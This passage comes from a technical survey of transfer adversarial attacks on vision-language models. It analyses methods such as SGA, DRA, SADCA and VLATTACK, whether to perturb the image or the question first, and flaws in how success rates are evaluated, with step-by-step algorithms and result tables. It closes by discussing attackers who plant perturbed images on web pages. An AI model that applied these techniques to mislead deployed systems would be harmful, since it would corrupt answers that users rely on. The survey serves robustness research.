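Take an image with just two pixel values, $\mu = 1$, and a step size of 1. The first value starts at 120.

| Step | Raw gradient | After dividing | Running sum $m$ | First value, PGD | First value, momentum |
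|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) | 121 | 121 |
| 2 | (−1, 3) | (−0.25, 0.75) | (0.50, 1.00) | 120 | 122 |

The raw gradient for the first value changes sign at step 2, so PGD undoes its first step. The running sum is still positive, so the attack with momentum keeps moving the value in the same direction. But if the first entry of the next divided gradient were −0.75, the sum would fall to −0.25 and the attack would reverse direction.

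Some variants also account for upcoming steps. NI-FGSM computes the gradient at the point the image would reach by following the running sum, and HRA, from 2026, combines past gradients with estimates of future ones.

### How much momentum adds

Zheng and colleagues ran the cleanest test of momentum. They started from FGA-T, which combines their feature guidance loss with a text attack, and averaged its image gradients over several image sizes. They then added momentum and changed nothing else. Both versions ran for ten steps with a perturbation budget of 2/255.

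| Surrogate → target | Without momentum (%) | With momentum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → ALBEF | 99.06 | 97.60 |
| ALBEF → TCL | 46.89 | 52.27 |
| TCL → ALBEF | 44.84 | 50.78 |
| ALBEF → CLIP (transformer) | 36.07 | 36.93 |
| CLIP (transformer) → ALBEF | 12.93 | 13.56 |
| CLIP (transformer) → CLIP (convolutional) | 42.78 | 44.44 |
| CLIP (convolutional) → CLIP (transformer) | 35.34 | 37.42 |

Momentum raised the success rate for all twelve pairings of a surrogate with a different target, both for finding captions and for finding images. The gains were five or six points between ALBEF and TCL, but ranged from half a point to about two elsewhere. A gain of less than one point is fewer than ten images, so the smaller gains are believable only because momentum helped in every pairing. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern when they added momentum to SGA, with gains of 3.6 points from ALBEF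 to TCL and 0.6 from ALBEF to the transformer version of CLIP.

The gains on CLIP are small partly because momentum changes only the image, while most of the success there already comes from replacing a word. Momentum may also help mainly when the surrogate's gradient already points in a useful direction. It can steady that direction, but it adds no information about what a target model unlike the surrogate responds to.

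The small drop in attack performance on the surrogate fits this explanation. After the gradient changes direction, an attack with momentum may continue in the old direction for a step or more, so the final image fits the surrogate a little less closely.

Lu and colleagues had earlier reached a much less favourable conclusion. They added momentum, or random resizing and padding, to two older attacks made on ALBEF:

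| Attack | ALBEF (%) | TCL (%) | CLIP (transformer) (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text separately | 65.69 | 17.60 | 31.17 |
| … with momentum | 58.81 | 16.02 | 23.07 |
| … with resizing and padding | 56.41 | 16.75 | 24.17 |
| Co-Attack | 77.16 | 15.21 | 23.60 |
| … with momentum | 64.86 | 25.40 | 24.91 |
| … with resizing and padding | 47.03 | 22.23 | 25.64 |

They described the improvement in transfer as minimal and argued that methods from image classification don't carry over unless an attack also accounts for how image and text interact. Calling it minimal understates the result for Co-Attack, since momentum raised its success on TCL by ten points.

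With momentum, the separate attacks' success on CLIP fell by eight points, to below the 29.33% that word replacement reaches alone. This is odd because momentum affects only the image. A version of the attack in an appendix to the same paper may explain the fall. It targets every vector in the embedding rather than a single summary vector, and its word replacements reach only 23.31% on CLIP. If the runs with momentum used this version, the fall has little to do with momentum.

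### SGA: several sizes and several captions

SGA, the set-level guidance attack, was the first of these attacks to build augmentation into both inputs. For an image with five captions, it works like this:

1. In each caption, replace the word that most reduces the match with the clean image.
2. Make copies of the current image at 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times its size, and add a little random noise to each.
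3. Compute the similarity of every copy to every altered caption, and take a PGD step on the image that lowers the total. Ten such steps produce the adversarial image.
4. Go back to the original caption and choose a replacement word again, this time to reduce the match with the adversarial image.

The image step minimises

$$\sum_{s=1}^{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} \cos\big(E(r_s(x')),\, T(t'_m)\big)$$

where $r_s$ resizes the image to the $s$-th size and $t'_m$ is the $m$-th altered caption. A cosine is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1, so this double sum equals the dot product of two single sums, one over the copies and one over the captions. The 25 comparisons therefore take only five passes through the image encoder.

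Using the whole set also changes which steps improve the attack's objective. Suppose a step lowers the image's similarity to one caption from 0.3 to 0.1 but raises its similarity to another from 0.3 to 0.5. This step would improve the objective of an attack guided by the first caption alone, but not SGA's, because the total similarity is unchanged.

Lu and colleagues varied the two sets separately, with ALBEF as the surrogate and TCL as the target:

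| Image sizes | Captions | Success on TCL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | about 5 | 34.04 |
| 3 (0.75 to 1.25) | about 5 | 44.57 |
| 5 (0.5 to 1.5) | about 5 | 45.94 |
| 7 (0.25 to 1.75) | about 5 | 44.15 |
| 5 | 1 | 40.04 |
| 5 | 2 | 45.52 |

Resizing added twelve points and the extra captions added six. Almost all of each gain came from the first few additions. The widest range of sizes did slightly worse, perhaps because a photograph shrunk to a quarter of its size loses much of what the caption describes.

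Gao, Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison at 8/255 in *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region* (2024). Resizing raised success from 70.07% to 87.88% on TCL, from 30.55% to 36.69% on the transformer version of CLIP, and from 32.31% to 39.59% on the convolutional one. On ALBEF, the surrogate, the rate was 99.9% with or without resizing, so an attacker who measured success only there would not have seen the benefit. The large gain on TCL, which has the same architecture as ALBEF, also shows that resizing does more than prepare an image for a different input size.

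### SA-Attack: more kinds of augmentation

SGA's only image transformations are resizing and weak noise, and its extra captions all come from the dataset. *SA-Attack* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2023) adds more variety to both the text and the images. It replaces words in the text with synonyms, and inserts, swaps and deletes words at random. It also cuts each image into blocks and applies a random operation to each block, such as a shift, flip, rotation or change of scale.

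SA-Attack runs PGD with SGA's resized copies of the image, pushing the image away from the original and augmented captions. It uses the block-transformed images only after PGD, to choose the final replacement word.

With image perturbations limited to 2/255, SA-Attack beat SGA on all twelve pairings of different source and target models, but usually by about three percentage points or less. From ALBEF to TCL, SA-Attack succeeded 48.16% of the time and SGA 46.05%. The largest gain was from the transformer version of CLIP to the convolutional one, where success rose from 39.59% to 45.72%. Using eight or twelve augmented copies instead of four made almost no difference. He and colleagues varied only the number of copies, so their results don't show whether the text or the image augmentation produced the gain.

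### DRA and SA-AET: sampling back towards the clean image

Resizing gives several views of one point in the attack's path. Gao and colleagues argue that all of these views stay close to an image that the surrogate has already shaped, so the attack can still overfit. Their method, DRA, also samples points nearer the clean image, which owes nothing to the surrogate. At each step it considers a triangle whose corners are the clean image $x$, the previous adversarial image $x_{t-1}$ and the current one $x_t$:

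$$e_k = \beta x + \gamma x_{t-1} + \eta x_t, \qquad \beta + \gamma + \eta = 1$$

If a pixel value is 120 in the clean image, 124 in the previous one and 126 in the current one, weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give a sample with the value 122.5. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Draw five samples from the triangle, and compute a signed gradient step at each.
2. Try each of the five steps on the current image, and see which one most reduces the match with the text.
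3. Resize the winning sample to several sizes, as in SGA.
4. Compute the gradient over these copies, and apply its sign to the current image.

DRA therefore computes its gradient at one point and applies it at another. It also chooses the last word differently. SGA compares candidate words with the finished adversarial image, while DRA compares them with all three corners of the final triangle, weighting the clean image 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each.

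These are the results at 8/255:

| Surrogate → target | SGA (%) | DRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → TCL | 87.88 | 91.57 |
| ALBEF → CLIP (transformer) | 36.69 | 46.26 |
| CLIP (transformer) → ALBEF | 22.42 | 27.84 |
| CLIP (transformer) → CLIP (convolutional) | 53.26 | 64.88 |

In the ablation, removing the triangle sampling did the most harm on TCL, while the new way of choosing the word mattered most on the two CLIP models. Cutting the clean image's weight from 0.6 to 0.2 and giving the difference to the previous adversarial image lowered success on the transformer version of CLIP from 46.26% to 41.96%. Dropping the previous image and giving its weight to the current one lowered success by only a quarter of a percentage point. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' finding that choosing the word with the adversarial image alone can hurt transfer to CLIP.

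In VQA, an attacker often can't change the question, so improvement in the altered image alone matters more. In the captioning test, SGA's images, made on ALBEF, lowered BLIP's CIDEr score from 133.3 to 91.4, and DRA's lowered it to 88.3. So the triangle sampling seems to improve the image only a little, and much of DRA's lead in retrieval comes from better altered text.

SA-AET develops the same idea. It samples from a similar triangle and computes the attack in a feature space shared by image and text, to make the attack depend less on the surrogate. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, its success rate when transferring from ALBEF to the transformer version of CLIP was nearly ten points higher than DRA's own figure, although the two results come from different papers.

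### SADCA: crops, flips and joined captions

By 2026, attacks on vision-language models had begun to use the stronger transformations that were already common in image classification. For each image step, SADCA makes a set of copies as follows:

1. Cut out a random region covering between 40% and 80% of the image.
2. Enlarge the region.
3. Apply one more random operation, such as a rotation, a flip or a change of brightness.

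It also joins pairs of altered captions into longer ones and uses momentum. Li and colleagues intend the crops to focus the attack on smaller parts of the scene, and the joined captions to cover more of the scene's content at once.

Li and colleagues used a strengthened version of SA-AET as a comparison, and it gives the best indication of what such transformations contribute. Adding augmentation and extra steps more than doubled its success in transferring attacks from the transformer version of CLIP to ALBEF. No change of loss described so far has produced as large a gain between dissimilar models. But this version added the augmentation and the steps together, so it isn't clear how much either would do alone.

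### More steps, and smaller ones

More iterations do not always improve transfer. Tao and colleagues attacked the image classifier Inception-v3 with adversarial images made on ResNet-50, using a perturbation limit of 16/255. The plain signed-step attack fooled Inception-v3 37.1% of the time after two iterations but only 15.5% after twenty. Momentum reduced this decline but did not prevent it.

They blame the sign. A signed step of size $\alpha$ can be rewritten as an ordinary gradient step:

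$$\alpha \operatorname{sign}(g_i) = \frac{\alpha}{|g_i|}\, g_i$$

so the effective step size for pixel value $i$ is $\alpha/|g_i|$. Near a maximum of the loss, the gradient shrinks and this step size grows, which is the opposite of what an optimiser needs. If the loss is highest at 121.5 and the step is 1, the value jumps between 121 and 122 forever.

Their fix, called MDCS, keeps a separate multiplier $d_i$ for each pixel value and never lets it increase:

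$$d_{t,i} = \min\left(\frac{1}{|m_{t+1,i}|},\; d_{t-1,i}\right)$$

The attack then moves the value by $\alpha_t\, d_{t,i}\, m_{t+1,i}$, where $\alpha_t$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$. Suppose the running sum for one pixel value is 4 at one step and 1 at the next, and the multiplier $d_{t,i}$ is 1/4 both times. The second move is then about a quarter of the first. Using only the sign of the running sum would have made both moves the same size.

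(The published algorithm starts $d$ at 1 and divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values. In an image with hundreds of thousands of pixel values, the entries of $m$ would then be far below 1, and $d$ would never change. Dividing by the mean absolute value, as Zheng and colleagues do, avoids this.)

Tao and colleagues prove that with these steps, the loss of the average image along the path approaches the maximum within the budget at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ steps. The proof assumes that the loss is concave within the budget, with a single peak, and it covers only the surrogate's loss. They report that the method improved success rates and stability in experiments on classification, retrieval and VQA.

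Overfitting to the surrogate is another possible cause of the decline, besides oscillation. The success rate was measured on the target, where it could fall as the attack fitted the surrogate more closely with every step. If overfitting is part of the cause, a better optimiser could make it worse. Random transformations give an attack new views of the image at every step, which would make overfitting harder and might explain why running 50 steps did not hurt SADCA.

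### Transformations that change the answer

A caption such as "A pizza on a wooden table" is still true when the photograph is flipped, but the answer to a question about the photograph may not be. In 2020, in work on augmenting training data for VQA models, Tang and colleagues pointed out that rotating or flipping an image can change the right answer to a question about direction. The same problem arises in an attack that tries to make a particular answer less likely.

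Mirroring a photograph can change the correct answer to a question such as "Is the fork to the left of the pizza?" If the answer is "yes" for the original and "no" for the mirrored copy, a good surrogate might give "yes" a probability of 0.9 on the original and only 0.1 on the copy. The attack raises the loss $-\log p(\text{yes})$ on both. The gradient of this loss with respect to the model's score for "yes" has size $1 - p(\text{yes})$, which is 0.1 for the original and 0.9 for the mirrored copy, so the misleading copy has nine times the weight of the original at the level of the model's scores.

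The mirrored copy also works against the attack. To make "yes" even less likely on that copy, the attack has to make the fork look more clearly on the right. In the original orientation, this change makes the fork look more clearly on the left, which supports the correct answer.

Crops cause a similar problem with counting. If half of the pizza falls outside the crop, four slices remain, and lowering the probability of "8" on that copy accomplishes nothing. The following guide applies this reasoning to the transformations used in these attacks:

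| Transformation | Usually keeps the answer? | Questions at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate resizing of the whole image | Yes | Small text, small objects |
| Weak noise | Yes | Few |
| Small shift or padding | Yes | Objects at the edge |
| Change of brightness | Mostly | Time of day, shades of colour |
| Flip | No, for many questions | Left and right, written text, clocks |
| Large rotation | No, for many questions | Direction, position, written text |
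| Crop | No, for many questions | Counting, presence, position |
| Flipping or shifting separate blocks | No, for many questions | Counting, position, written text |

Resizing is therefore the natural default, and it also has the clearest ablation results. In TextVQA, though, the answer is often a few small letters on a sign, and even a half-size copy of the image may be too small to read.

Sampling from DRA's triangle doesn't change how a person would answer any type of question about the image. All three corners are within the budget, so their pixel values differ from the clean ones by at most $\epsilon$, and so do those of any weighted average of the corners. Momentum doesn't change the person's answer either, because it reuses gradients and doesn't transform the image.

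An attacker who wants the stronger transformations has two ways to use them. One is to correct the answer along with the image, for instance by swapping "yes" and "no" for the mirrored fork. This is easy for flips but not for random crops, since someone would have to count the slices in each one. The other is to drop the answer from the loss and compare features instead:

$$\cos\big(E(A_k(x')),\, E(A_k(x))\big)$$

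Here the attack applies the same flip or crop to the altered and clean images and tries to make their features differ. It uses no labels, so the flip or crop can't make a label wrong. QAVA's loss also uses no labels, so it could safely add augmentation too. VQAttack's feature loss could use transformed copies in the same way, but its masked-answer loss would need transformations that don't change the answer.

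Changes to the question should also preserve its answer. Just as SGA uses several captions for an image, an attack can use several wordings of one question, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?" and "How many slices has the pizza been cut into?" Both have the answer "8", so the attack can average over them. SA-Attack's random swaps and deletions are riskier. For example, swapping two words turns "Is the fork left of the knife?" into "Is the knife left of the fork?", which has a different answer.

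## Should the image or the text be attacked first, and which matters more?

An attacker who can alter both an image and the question about it has to decide which to alter first and which to spend more effort on. These decisions are separate, since an attack can start with the question and still do most of its damage through the image.

The experiments on whether to attack the image or the text first used image-text retrieval and visual entailment, and none used VQA. Several VQA experiments compared the damage from altered images with the damage from altered questions, but most gave the attacker full access to the model.

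### What changes with the order

The order of the attacks matters only if the second alteration depends on the first. Let $x$ and $t$ be the original image and text, and $x'$ and $t'$ their altered versions. Let $X(x; t)$ be the result of moving $x$ away from $t$, and $T(t; x)$ the result of replacing a word in $t$ to move it away from $x$.

SimVLA (Ren and colleagues) starts with the text. CoGA (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) starts with the image and needs only the target's encoders. SGA alters the text both before and after altering the image.

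| Order | Altered image | Altered text | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, image | $X(x;\, t')$ | $T(t;\, x)$ | SimVLA |
| Image, text | $X(x;\, t)$ | $T(t;\, x')$ | CoGA |
| Text, image, text | $X(x;\, T(t; x))$ | $T(t;\, x')$ | SGA, DRA, SA-AET |

FGA-T, the combined attack by Zheng and colleagues, also alters the text before the image, but it moves the image away from both the original and the altered text.

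In retrieval, it makes sense to attack the text first and fit the image to the altered caption, because the target model will compare the two. The argument for attacking the image first is that the best word to replace may depend on how the model represents the altered image. Switching from text-first to image-first changes both the text that guides the image attack and the image that guides the choice of word.

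### Image first: VLATTACK

Yin and colleagues start with the image in VLATTACK because pixel values vary continuously, so an attack can follow gradients. They also want to avoid altering the question when an altered image is enough. VLATTACK has the target's answers to guide it, and it stops as soon as one of them is wrong:

1. Take 20 PGD steps on the image with the block-wise similarity attack. This lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and altered features at every layer of the image encoder and the multimodal encoder, as VQAttack's feature loss later did. Then try the altered image on the target with the original question.
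2. If that fails, go back to the clean image and use BERT-Attack to reword the question, changing one word. Discard any version whose sentence embedding has a similarity of less than 0.95 to the original's, and try the others on the target.
3. If that fails too, combine the two in an iterative cross-search. Rank the reworded questions by their similarity to the original, and try the closest one with the altered image. If the target still answers correctly, take more steps on the image with this question in the loss, and try again. Then move on to the next question, keeping the image as it now is.

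The cross-search divides 20 image steps among the remaining reworded questions. If three remain, each gets six steps. If 50 remain, the attack uses only the 20 closest to the original and takes one step for each. With three questions, the whole attack needs at most ten queries to the target: one for the image, three for the questions and six for the combinations.

This order alters fewer questions, but it doesn't give the highest success rate. With ViLT on VQAv2 and 40 image steps in total, the success rate was highest with five steps before the text attack and fell as that number grew. Yin and colleagues still chose 20 because starting the text attack earlier alters more questions.

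VLATTACK's order also depends on feedback from the target model. An attacker who can't query the target doesn't know whether changing the image alone has worked, so can't use that to decide whether to alter the question. VQAttack, a method from the same group that makes no queries, instead alters the image throughout and updates the question at intervals.

### Text first: how SimVLA chooses the word

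BERT-Attack usually hides each word in turn and picks the one whose absence changes the text's embedding most. Ren and colleagues object that this ignores the image, although the attack is meant to break the match between image and text. SimVLA compares each shortened caption with the image instead:

$$w^{*} = \arg\max_{w}\ D\big(c,\; T_e(t_{\setminus w})\big), \qquad c = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} E(x + \delta_i)$$

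Here $t_{\setminus w}$ is the caption with word $w$ hidden, $T_e$ is the text encoder, $E$ is the image encoder and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The vector $c$ is the average embedding of four noisy copies of the image. The noise $\delta_i$, which can reach 32/255, is added only to these temporary copies.

Take the caption "My friend cut this pizza into eight slices", and suppose the distances are as follows:

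| Hidden word | Distance from the full caption | Distance from the image |
|---|---|---|
| "friend" | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| "pizza" | 0.25 | 0.80 |

BERT-Attack would replace "friend", because hiding that word changes the caption more than hiding "pizza" does, even though the photograph doesn't show the friend. SimVLA would replace "pizza", because the caption fits the photograph worst without that word.

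SimVLA then picks the substitute least similar to $c$. Before altering the image, it edits its working copy of the caption, removing the word least related to the image so that the image attack focuses on the more relevant words. The caption sent to the target keeps the removed word.

### What the tests of order found

Ren and colleagues tested these choices on Flickr30K retrieval, with ALBEF as the surrogate, a pixel budget of 2/255 and one replaced word. The table gives success rates for finding a caption for an image:

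| Version of SimVLA | CLIP (transformer) (%) | CLIP (convolutional) (%) | TCL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack: text, image | 52.52 | 56.69 | 63.65 |
| Image, text | 41.60 | 49.94 | 62.44 |
| Text, image, text | 45.77 | 51.78 | 62.65 |
| Word chosen without the image | 41.60 | 50.18 | 60.85 |
| Least relevant word kept | 51.49 | 57.18 | 63.54 |
| Plain PGD on the image | 50.67 | 55.09 | 59.43 |

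Attacking the text first worked much better than attacking the image first on the transformer version of CLIP (a success rate of 52.52% against 41.60%), but made little difference on TCL (63.65% against 62.44%). The TCL gap is too small to show which order is better, because two of the paper's tables give different TCL success rates, 60.85% and 61.85%, for what appears to be the same configuration, with the word chosen from the text alone.

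Ren and colleagues' results suggest that only the smaller part of the advantage comes from the altered text giving the image attack a better target, which is the explanation they offer. The "text, image, text" version fits the image to an altered caption, as the full attack does, but chooses the final word with the altered image. That change alone lowers performance by 6.75 points on the transformer version of CLIP. The "image, text" version also fits the image to the original caption, which lowers performance by another 4.17 points. The two losses are 4.91 and 1.84 points on the convolutional version, and 1.00 and 0.21 on TCL.

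So most of the advantage of attacking the text first seems to come from using the clean image to choose the word. This comparison assumes that both versions choose their final word by the same method. A direct test would alter the image first but still use the clean image to choose the word.

The same reasoning may explain what happened when Ren and colleagues removed the third stage from other attacks:

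| Attack | CLIP (transformer): with → without (%) | CLIP (convolutional): with → without (%) | TCL: with → without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 32.39 → 35.71 | 35.12 → 42.82 | 45.84 → 46.68 |
| DRA | 36.69 → 36.56 | 39.59 → 42.70 | 48.16 → 47.10 |
| SA-AET | 37.81 → 38.18 | 45.40 → 44.17 | 54.69 → 53.00 |

Removing the third stage improved SGA on all three targets, but the results for DRA and SA-AET were mixed. SGA's third stage uses only the altered image to choose the word, while DRA and SA-AET also use the clean one, so their third stage probably fits the surrogate less closely. Ren and colleagues conclude that removing the stage helps all three attacks on average, but SA-AET's average over the twelve success rates they list fell slightly, from 37.2% to 36.9%. Those rates also cover finding images and a stricter measure of success.

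Wu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about order. They tested CoGA on visual entailment, guiding the text attack with different combinations of clean and altered inputs, and found that altering the image first worked best. But CoGA has access to the target's own encoders, so it benefits from fitting the word closely to the altered image. In SimVLA's tests, the attacker had only a surrogate, so a word fitted to the altered image was partly fitted to the surrogate. CoGA also uses the original text to attack the image in either order, so altering the text first couldn't improve the image attack.

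It isn't clear that either result applies to VQA, because weakening the match between a photograph and a question doesn't necessarily change the answer.

### Image against text with full access to the model

Zheng and colleagues compared the two inputs on VQAv2 and other tasks, with full access to the fine-tuned models. They allowed one replaced word or a pixel change of 2/255. These are the models' accuracies, so a lower number means a stronger attack:

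| Task | No attack (%) | Text altered (%) | Image altered, feature deviation (%) | Image altered, FGA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA (ALBEF) | 75.83 | 45.47 | 52.78 | 48.70 |
| Visual entailment (ALBEF) | 79.91 | 55.09 | 42.72 | 5.66 |
| Visual grounding (ALBEF) | 58.44 | 49.17 | 45.78 | 36.54 |
| Reasoning about two images (BEiT-3) | 83.54 | 69.59 | 63.10 | 0.93 |

VQA was the only one of the four tasks on which altering the text hurt performance more than altering the image. Replacing one word lowered ALBEF's accuracy by 30 points, while the stronger of the two image attacks lowered it by 27. Combining the text attack with FGA lowered accuracy to 35.46%, ten points below the text attack alone.

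Guan, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models*, varied the number of replaced words. Their attack, JMTFA, uses the model's attention to find the image patches and words that contribute most to the answer. It then changes the pixels with PGD and the words with BERT-Attack. They tested it on 5,000 VQAv2 questions, again with full access to the models, and reported success rates:

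| Model | Image only (%) | One word (%) | Three words (%) | Image and three words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 57.98 | 18.69 | 50.95 | 85.52 |
| VisualBERT | 53.42 | 28.41 | 37.68 | 76.49 |
| LXMERT | 55.50 | 33.93 | 59.45 | 84.14 |
| VLE | 68.06 | 26.54 | 66.49 | 88.27 |

The pixel budget was 8/255, except for VLE, where it was 14/255. Altering the image did far more damage than replacing one word on every model. Replacing three words did slightly more damage than altering the image on LXMERT, about as much on VLE, and less on ViLT and VisualBERT.

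Guan and colleagues suggest that models with separate streams for image and text, such as LXMERT and VLE, rely more on the text than single-stream models like ViLT do. The three-word results fit this, but the study includes only two models of each kind. In their discussion, Guan and colleagues also misread the table in places. For example, they give 80.50% as VLE's result for the text attack, but it is VLE's result for an attack on both inputs at the smaller pixel budget.

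The difference in budgets explains much of the disagreement with Zheng and colleagues, who allowed at most a quarter as much pixel change. Pixel changes and word changes have no common unit, so "the text matters more" can only be true for a particular pair of limits on image and text changes.

SimVLA's retrieval results give an idea of the exchange rate. With ALBEF as the surrogate and the transformer version of CLIP as the target, Ren and colleagues started from one word and 2/255 and relaxed one limit at a time:

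| Replaced words, at 2/255 | Success (%) | Pixel budget, with one word | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.52 | 2/255 | 52.52 |
| 2 | 69.33 | 4/255 | 55.95 |
| 3 | 83.93 | 8/255 | 63.31 |
| 5 | 93.87 | 16/255 | 72.15 |

Replacing a second word raised the success rate almost as much as increasing the pixel budget eightfold. On TCL, which resembles the surrogate more closely, the pixel budget mattered more. A second word raised the success rate from 63.65% to 80.40%, while increasing the budget to 8/255 raised it to 82.82%. But a caption with five replaced words may describe a different picture, so the high success rates at the bottom of the word column are little evidence of weaknesses in the model.

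### Image against text when the attack has to transfer

VLATTACK's experiments come closer to a transfer setting, because the gradients come from the pre-trained model and the target is its fine-tuned version. Yin and colleagues allowed a pixel change of 16/255, and one replaced word with a sentence similarity above 0.95. UniTAB and OFA, two of their targets, generate answers word by word:

| Target | Image only (%) | Text only (%) | VLATTACK (%) |
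|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 65.20 | 17.24 | 78.05 |
| BLIP | 25.04 | 21.04 | 48.78 |
| UniTAB | 48.40 | 14.20 | 62.20 |
| OFA | 54.05 | 10.22 | 78.82 |

The image attack succeeded more often than the text attack on all four, but only slightly more often on BLIP. The comparison also depends on which image attack is used. Three older ones, DR, SSP and FDA, succeeded on BLIP only 7.04% to 11.84% of the time, well below the text attack's rate.

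The VQAttack paper has the only large comparison on VQA between different models. Yin and colleagues took five pre-trained models as surrogates and tested each on the fine-tuned versions of the other four, which gives twenty pairings per dataset. These are the averages over the twenty:

| Attack | Alters | VQAv2 (%) | TextVQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Question | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| SSP | Image | 19.9 | 13.0 |

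On VQAv2, SSP beat BERT-Attack in all twenty pairings. On TextVQA it won sixteen and lost the four with ViLT as the target. ViLT was also the hardest target for VQAttack, and it has no separate image encoder that could resemble the surrogate's. When image perturbations transfer poorly, replacing a word can be more effective, even though its own success rate is low. The image attacks DR and FDA had average success rates of 9.9% and 8.5% on VQAv2, hardly better than the text attack.

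Lu and colleagues found that in retrieval with a pixel limit of 2/255, altered images barely transferred and most of the success came from replaced words. The VQA comparison had the opposite result, but it also allowed eight times the pixel change and restricted the text more tightly. Nobody has run the transfer comparison on VQA with a small pixel limit and a loose text limit, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the task and how much from the limits.

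### Two very different results for one text attack

Wu and colleagues recommend concentrating on the text in tasks that depend heavily on language, such as VQA, and on the image in tasks that depend more on perception. This advice is about effort, since CoGA itself alters the image first. It relies largely on their result for BERT-Attack on ALBEF, which is more than seven times the one in the VQAttack paper:

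| Attack on ALBEF, VQAv2 | VQAttack paper (%) | CoGA paper (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack (text) | 8.24 | 60.26 |
| DR (image) | 20.42 | 20.42 |
| SSP (image) | 49.68 | 49.68 |
| Co-Attack (both) | 46.50 | 46.50 |

Three of the four results are identical to two decimal places, so Wu and colleagues very probably took them from the earlier paper. The fourth must come from somewhere else, but not from the VLATTACK paper, which has no results for ALBEF. Their BLIP results do seem to come from the VLATTACK paper, since those for BERT-Attack (21.04%), DR, SSP and Co-Attack all match.

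The lower figure fits the other results in the VQAttack paper. When Yin and colleagues ran BERT-Attack on the four other surrogates, it fooled ALBEF between 5.58% and 10.84% of the time. Text attacks depend little on the surrogate, so one would expect about 8% when ALBEF itself is the surrogate.

The higher figure is possible under looser limits. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, replacing one word removed 40% of ALBEF's accuracy, with no stated limit on how far the word's meaning could shift. Their attack also had full access to the fine-tuned model. In the JMTFA experiment, three words were enough for success rates between 38% and 66%.

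The number of words changed may matter more here than the similarity threshold. On ViLT, changing one word succeeded 18.69% of the time for Guan and colleagues, who required a similarity of only 0.5, and 17.24% of the time in the VLATTACK paper, which required 0.95. When Guan and colleagues changed three words instead of one, their success rate rose to 50.95%. Wu and colleagues don't give the limits for their BERT-Attack baseline, although CoGA's own text attack keeps replacing words until it has ten candidates. Looser limits are therefore a likely explanation for the 60.26%, though the table could also simply contain an error.

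Either way, the CoGA comparison is weak support for attacking the text first in VQA. If the text attack's score on ALBEF is 8.24% rather than 60.26%, it is the weakest attack on that model instead of the strongest of the older methods. On BLIP it beat the image attacks that Wu and colleagues included, but they left out VLATTACK's block-wise attack, which reached 25.04%. Zheng and colleagues' result is better evidence for attacking the text first, because they ran both attacks on the same model with the same scoring. Their result applies to an attacker who has full access to the model, replaces one word and has a small pixel budget.

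### When a new answer is not an error

All of these success rates compare the model's answer with the answer to the original question. If the attack has changed what the question asks, this comparison can go wrong in either direction. Suppose the photograph shows one box of pizza with eight slices in it:

| Question after the attack | Correct answer | Model's answer | Automatic score | What happened |
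|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How many pieces of pizza are there?" | 8 | 4 | Success | The attack fooled the model |
| "How many boxes of pizza are there?" | 1 | 1 | Success | The model was right |
| "How many boxes of pizza are there?" | 1 | 8 | Failure | The model was wrong |

The reported success rate therefore mixes two things. If $r$ is the share of altered questions that keep their original answer, then

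$$\text{reported success} = r\,e + (1 - r)\,c$$

where $e$ is the model's error rate on the questions that keep their answer, and $c$ is how often its answer to a changed question differs from the old one. Suppose $e$ is 10% and $c$ is 80%. If nine in ten questions keep their answer, the reported rate is 17%. If only three in ten do, it is 59%. The model is no easier to fool in one case than in the other, and yet the two rates differ about as much as the disputed ones for ALBEF.

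BERT-Attack is likely to find such changes, because it keeps whichever word affects the model's output most. If a model processes the question correctly, its output should change more with "boxes" than with "pieces". In one example, Wu and colleagues replace "flag" with "man" in "is there a flag in this picture". The model still answered "yes", and they list this as a failed attack. If the picture had contained a flag but no man, a correct "no" to the new question would have counted as a successful attack.

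The text limits reduce this problem but don't remove it. Guan and colleagues filtered out antonyms, but "boxes" is not an antonym of "slices". They also asked five students, all native English speakers, to score from 0 to 1 how well 1,000 altered questions kept the meaning of the originals. The average scores were between 0.42 and 0.60, depending on the model under attack. Guan and colleagues describe the altered questions as largely indistinguishable from the originals, which is hard to reconcile with those scores. Automatic measures can also miss changes in meaning. For SimVLA, Ren and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.951 between the original words and their replacements, but words with quite different meanings can have similar embeddings.

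The human check that Yin and colleagues ran for VLATTACK doesn't settle the matter either. The crowdworkers saw only the original questions, so they would have marked a correct answer to a changed question as wrong.

A better check would be to show people the original photograph with the altered question and ask them to answer it. A question would count towards the success rate only if people still gave the original answer. An easier alternative is to report results for the altered image with the original question separately, which avoids the problem because the question stays the same.

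Changed questions could also make attacks appear to transfer better than they do. Guan and colleagues altered images and questions using ViLT, then tested them on VisualBERT. These inputs succeeded 80.76% of the time, compared with 76.49% for inputs made on VisualBERT itself. In the CoGA experiments, inputs made on ALBEF fooled BLIP 42.20% of the time, compared with 44.10% for inputs made with BLIP's own encoders. Image perturbations usually lose much of their effect on another model, but a change to a question's meaning is the same for every model. Neither paper reports transfer results for the altered images separately, so this explanation is untested.

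### Which input the attacker can reach

The attacker may not have a choice between image and text. Zheng and colleagues argue for concentrating on images because small pixel changes don't affect what a person sees, images allow gradient steps, and attackers can more often get at the images than at the words. Users type their own questions, but a system may collect images automatically, for example from web pages that anyone can edit.

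An attacker who plants an image in this way can't use any of the orders above as designed, because the altered text never reaches the target. SimVLA and SGA would fit the image to a caption or question that nobody will submit. FGA-T's image attack suits this case better, since it also moves the image away from the original text. An attacker who doesn't know the question needs a method like QAVA, which uses unrelated questions.

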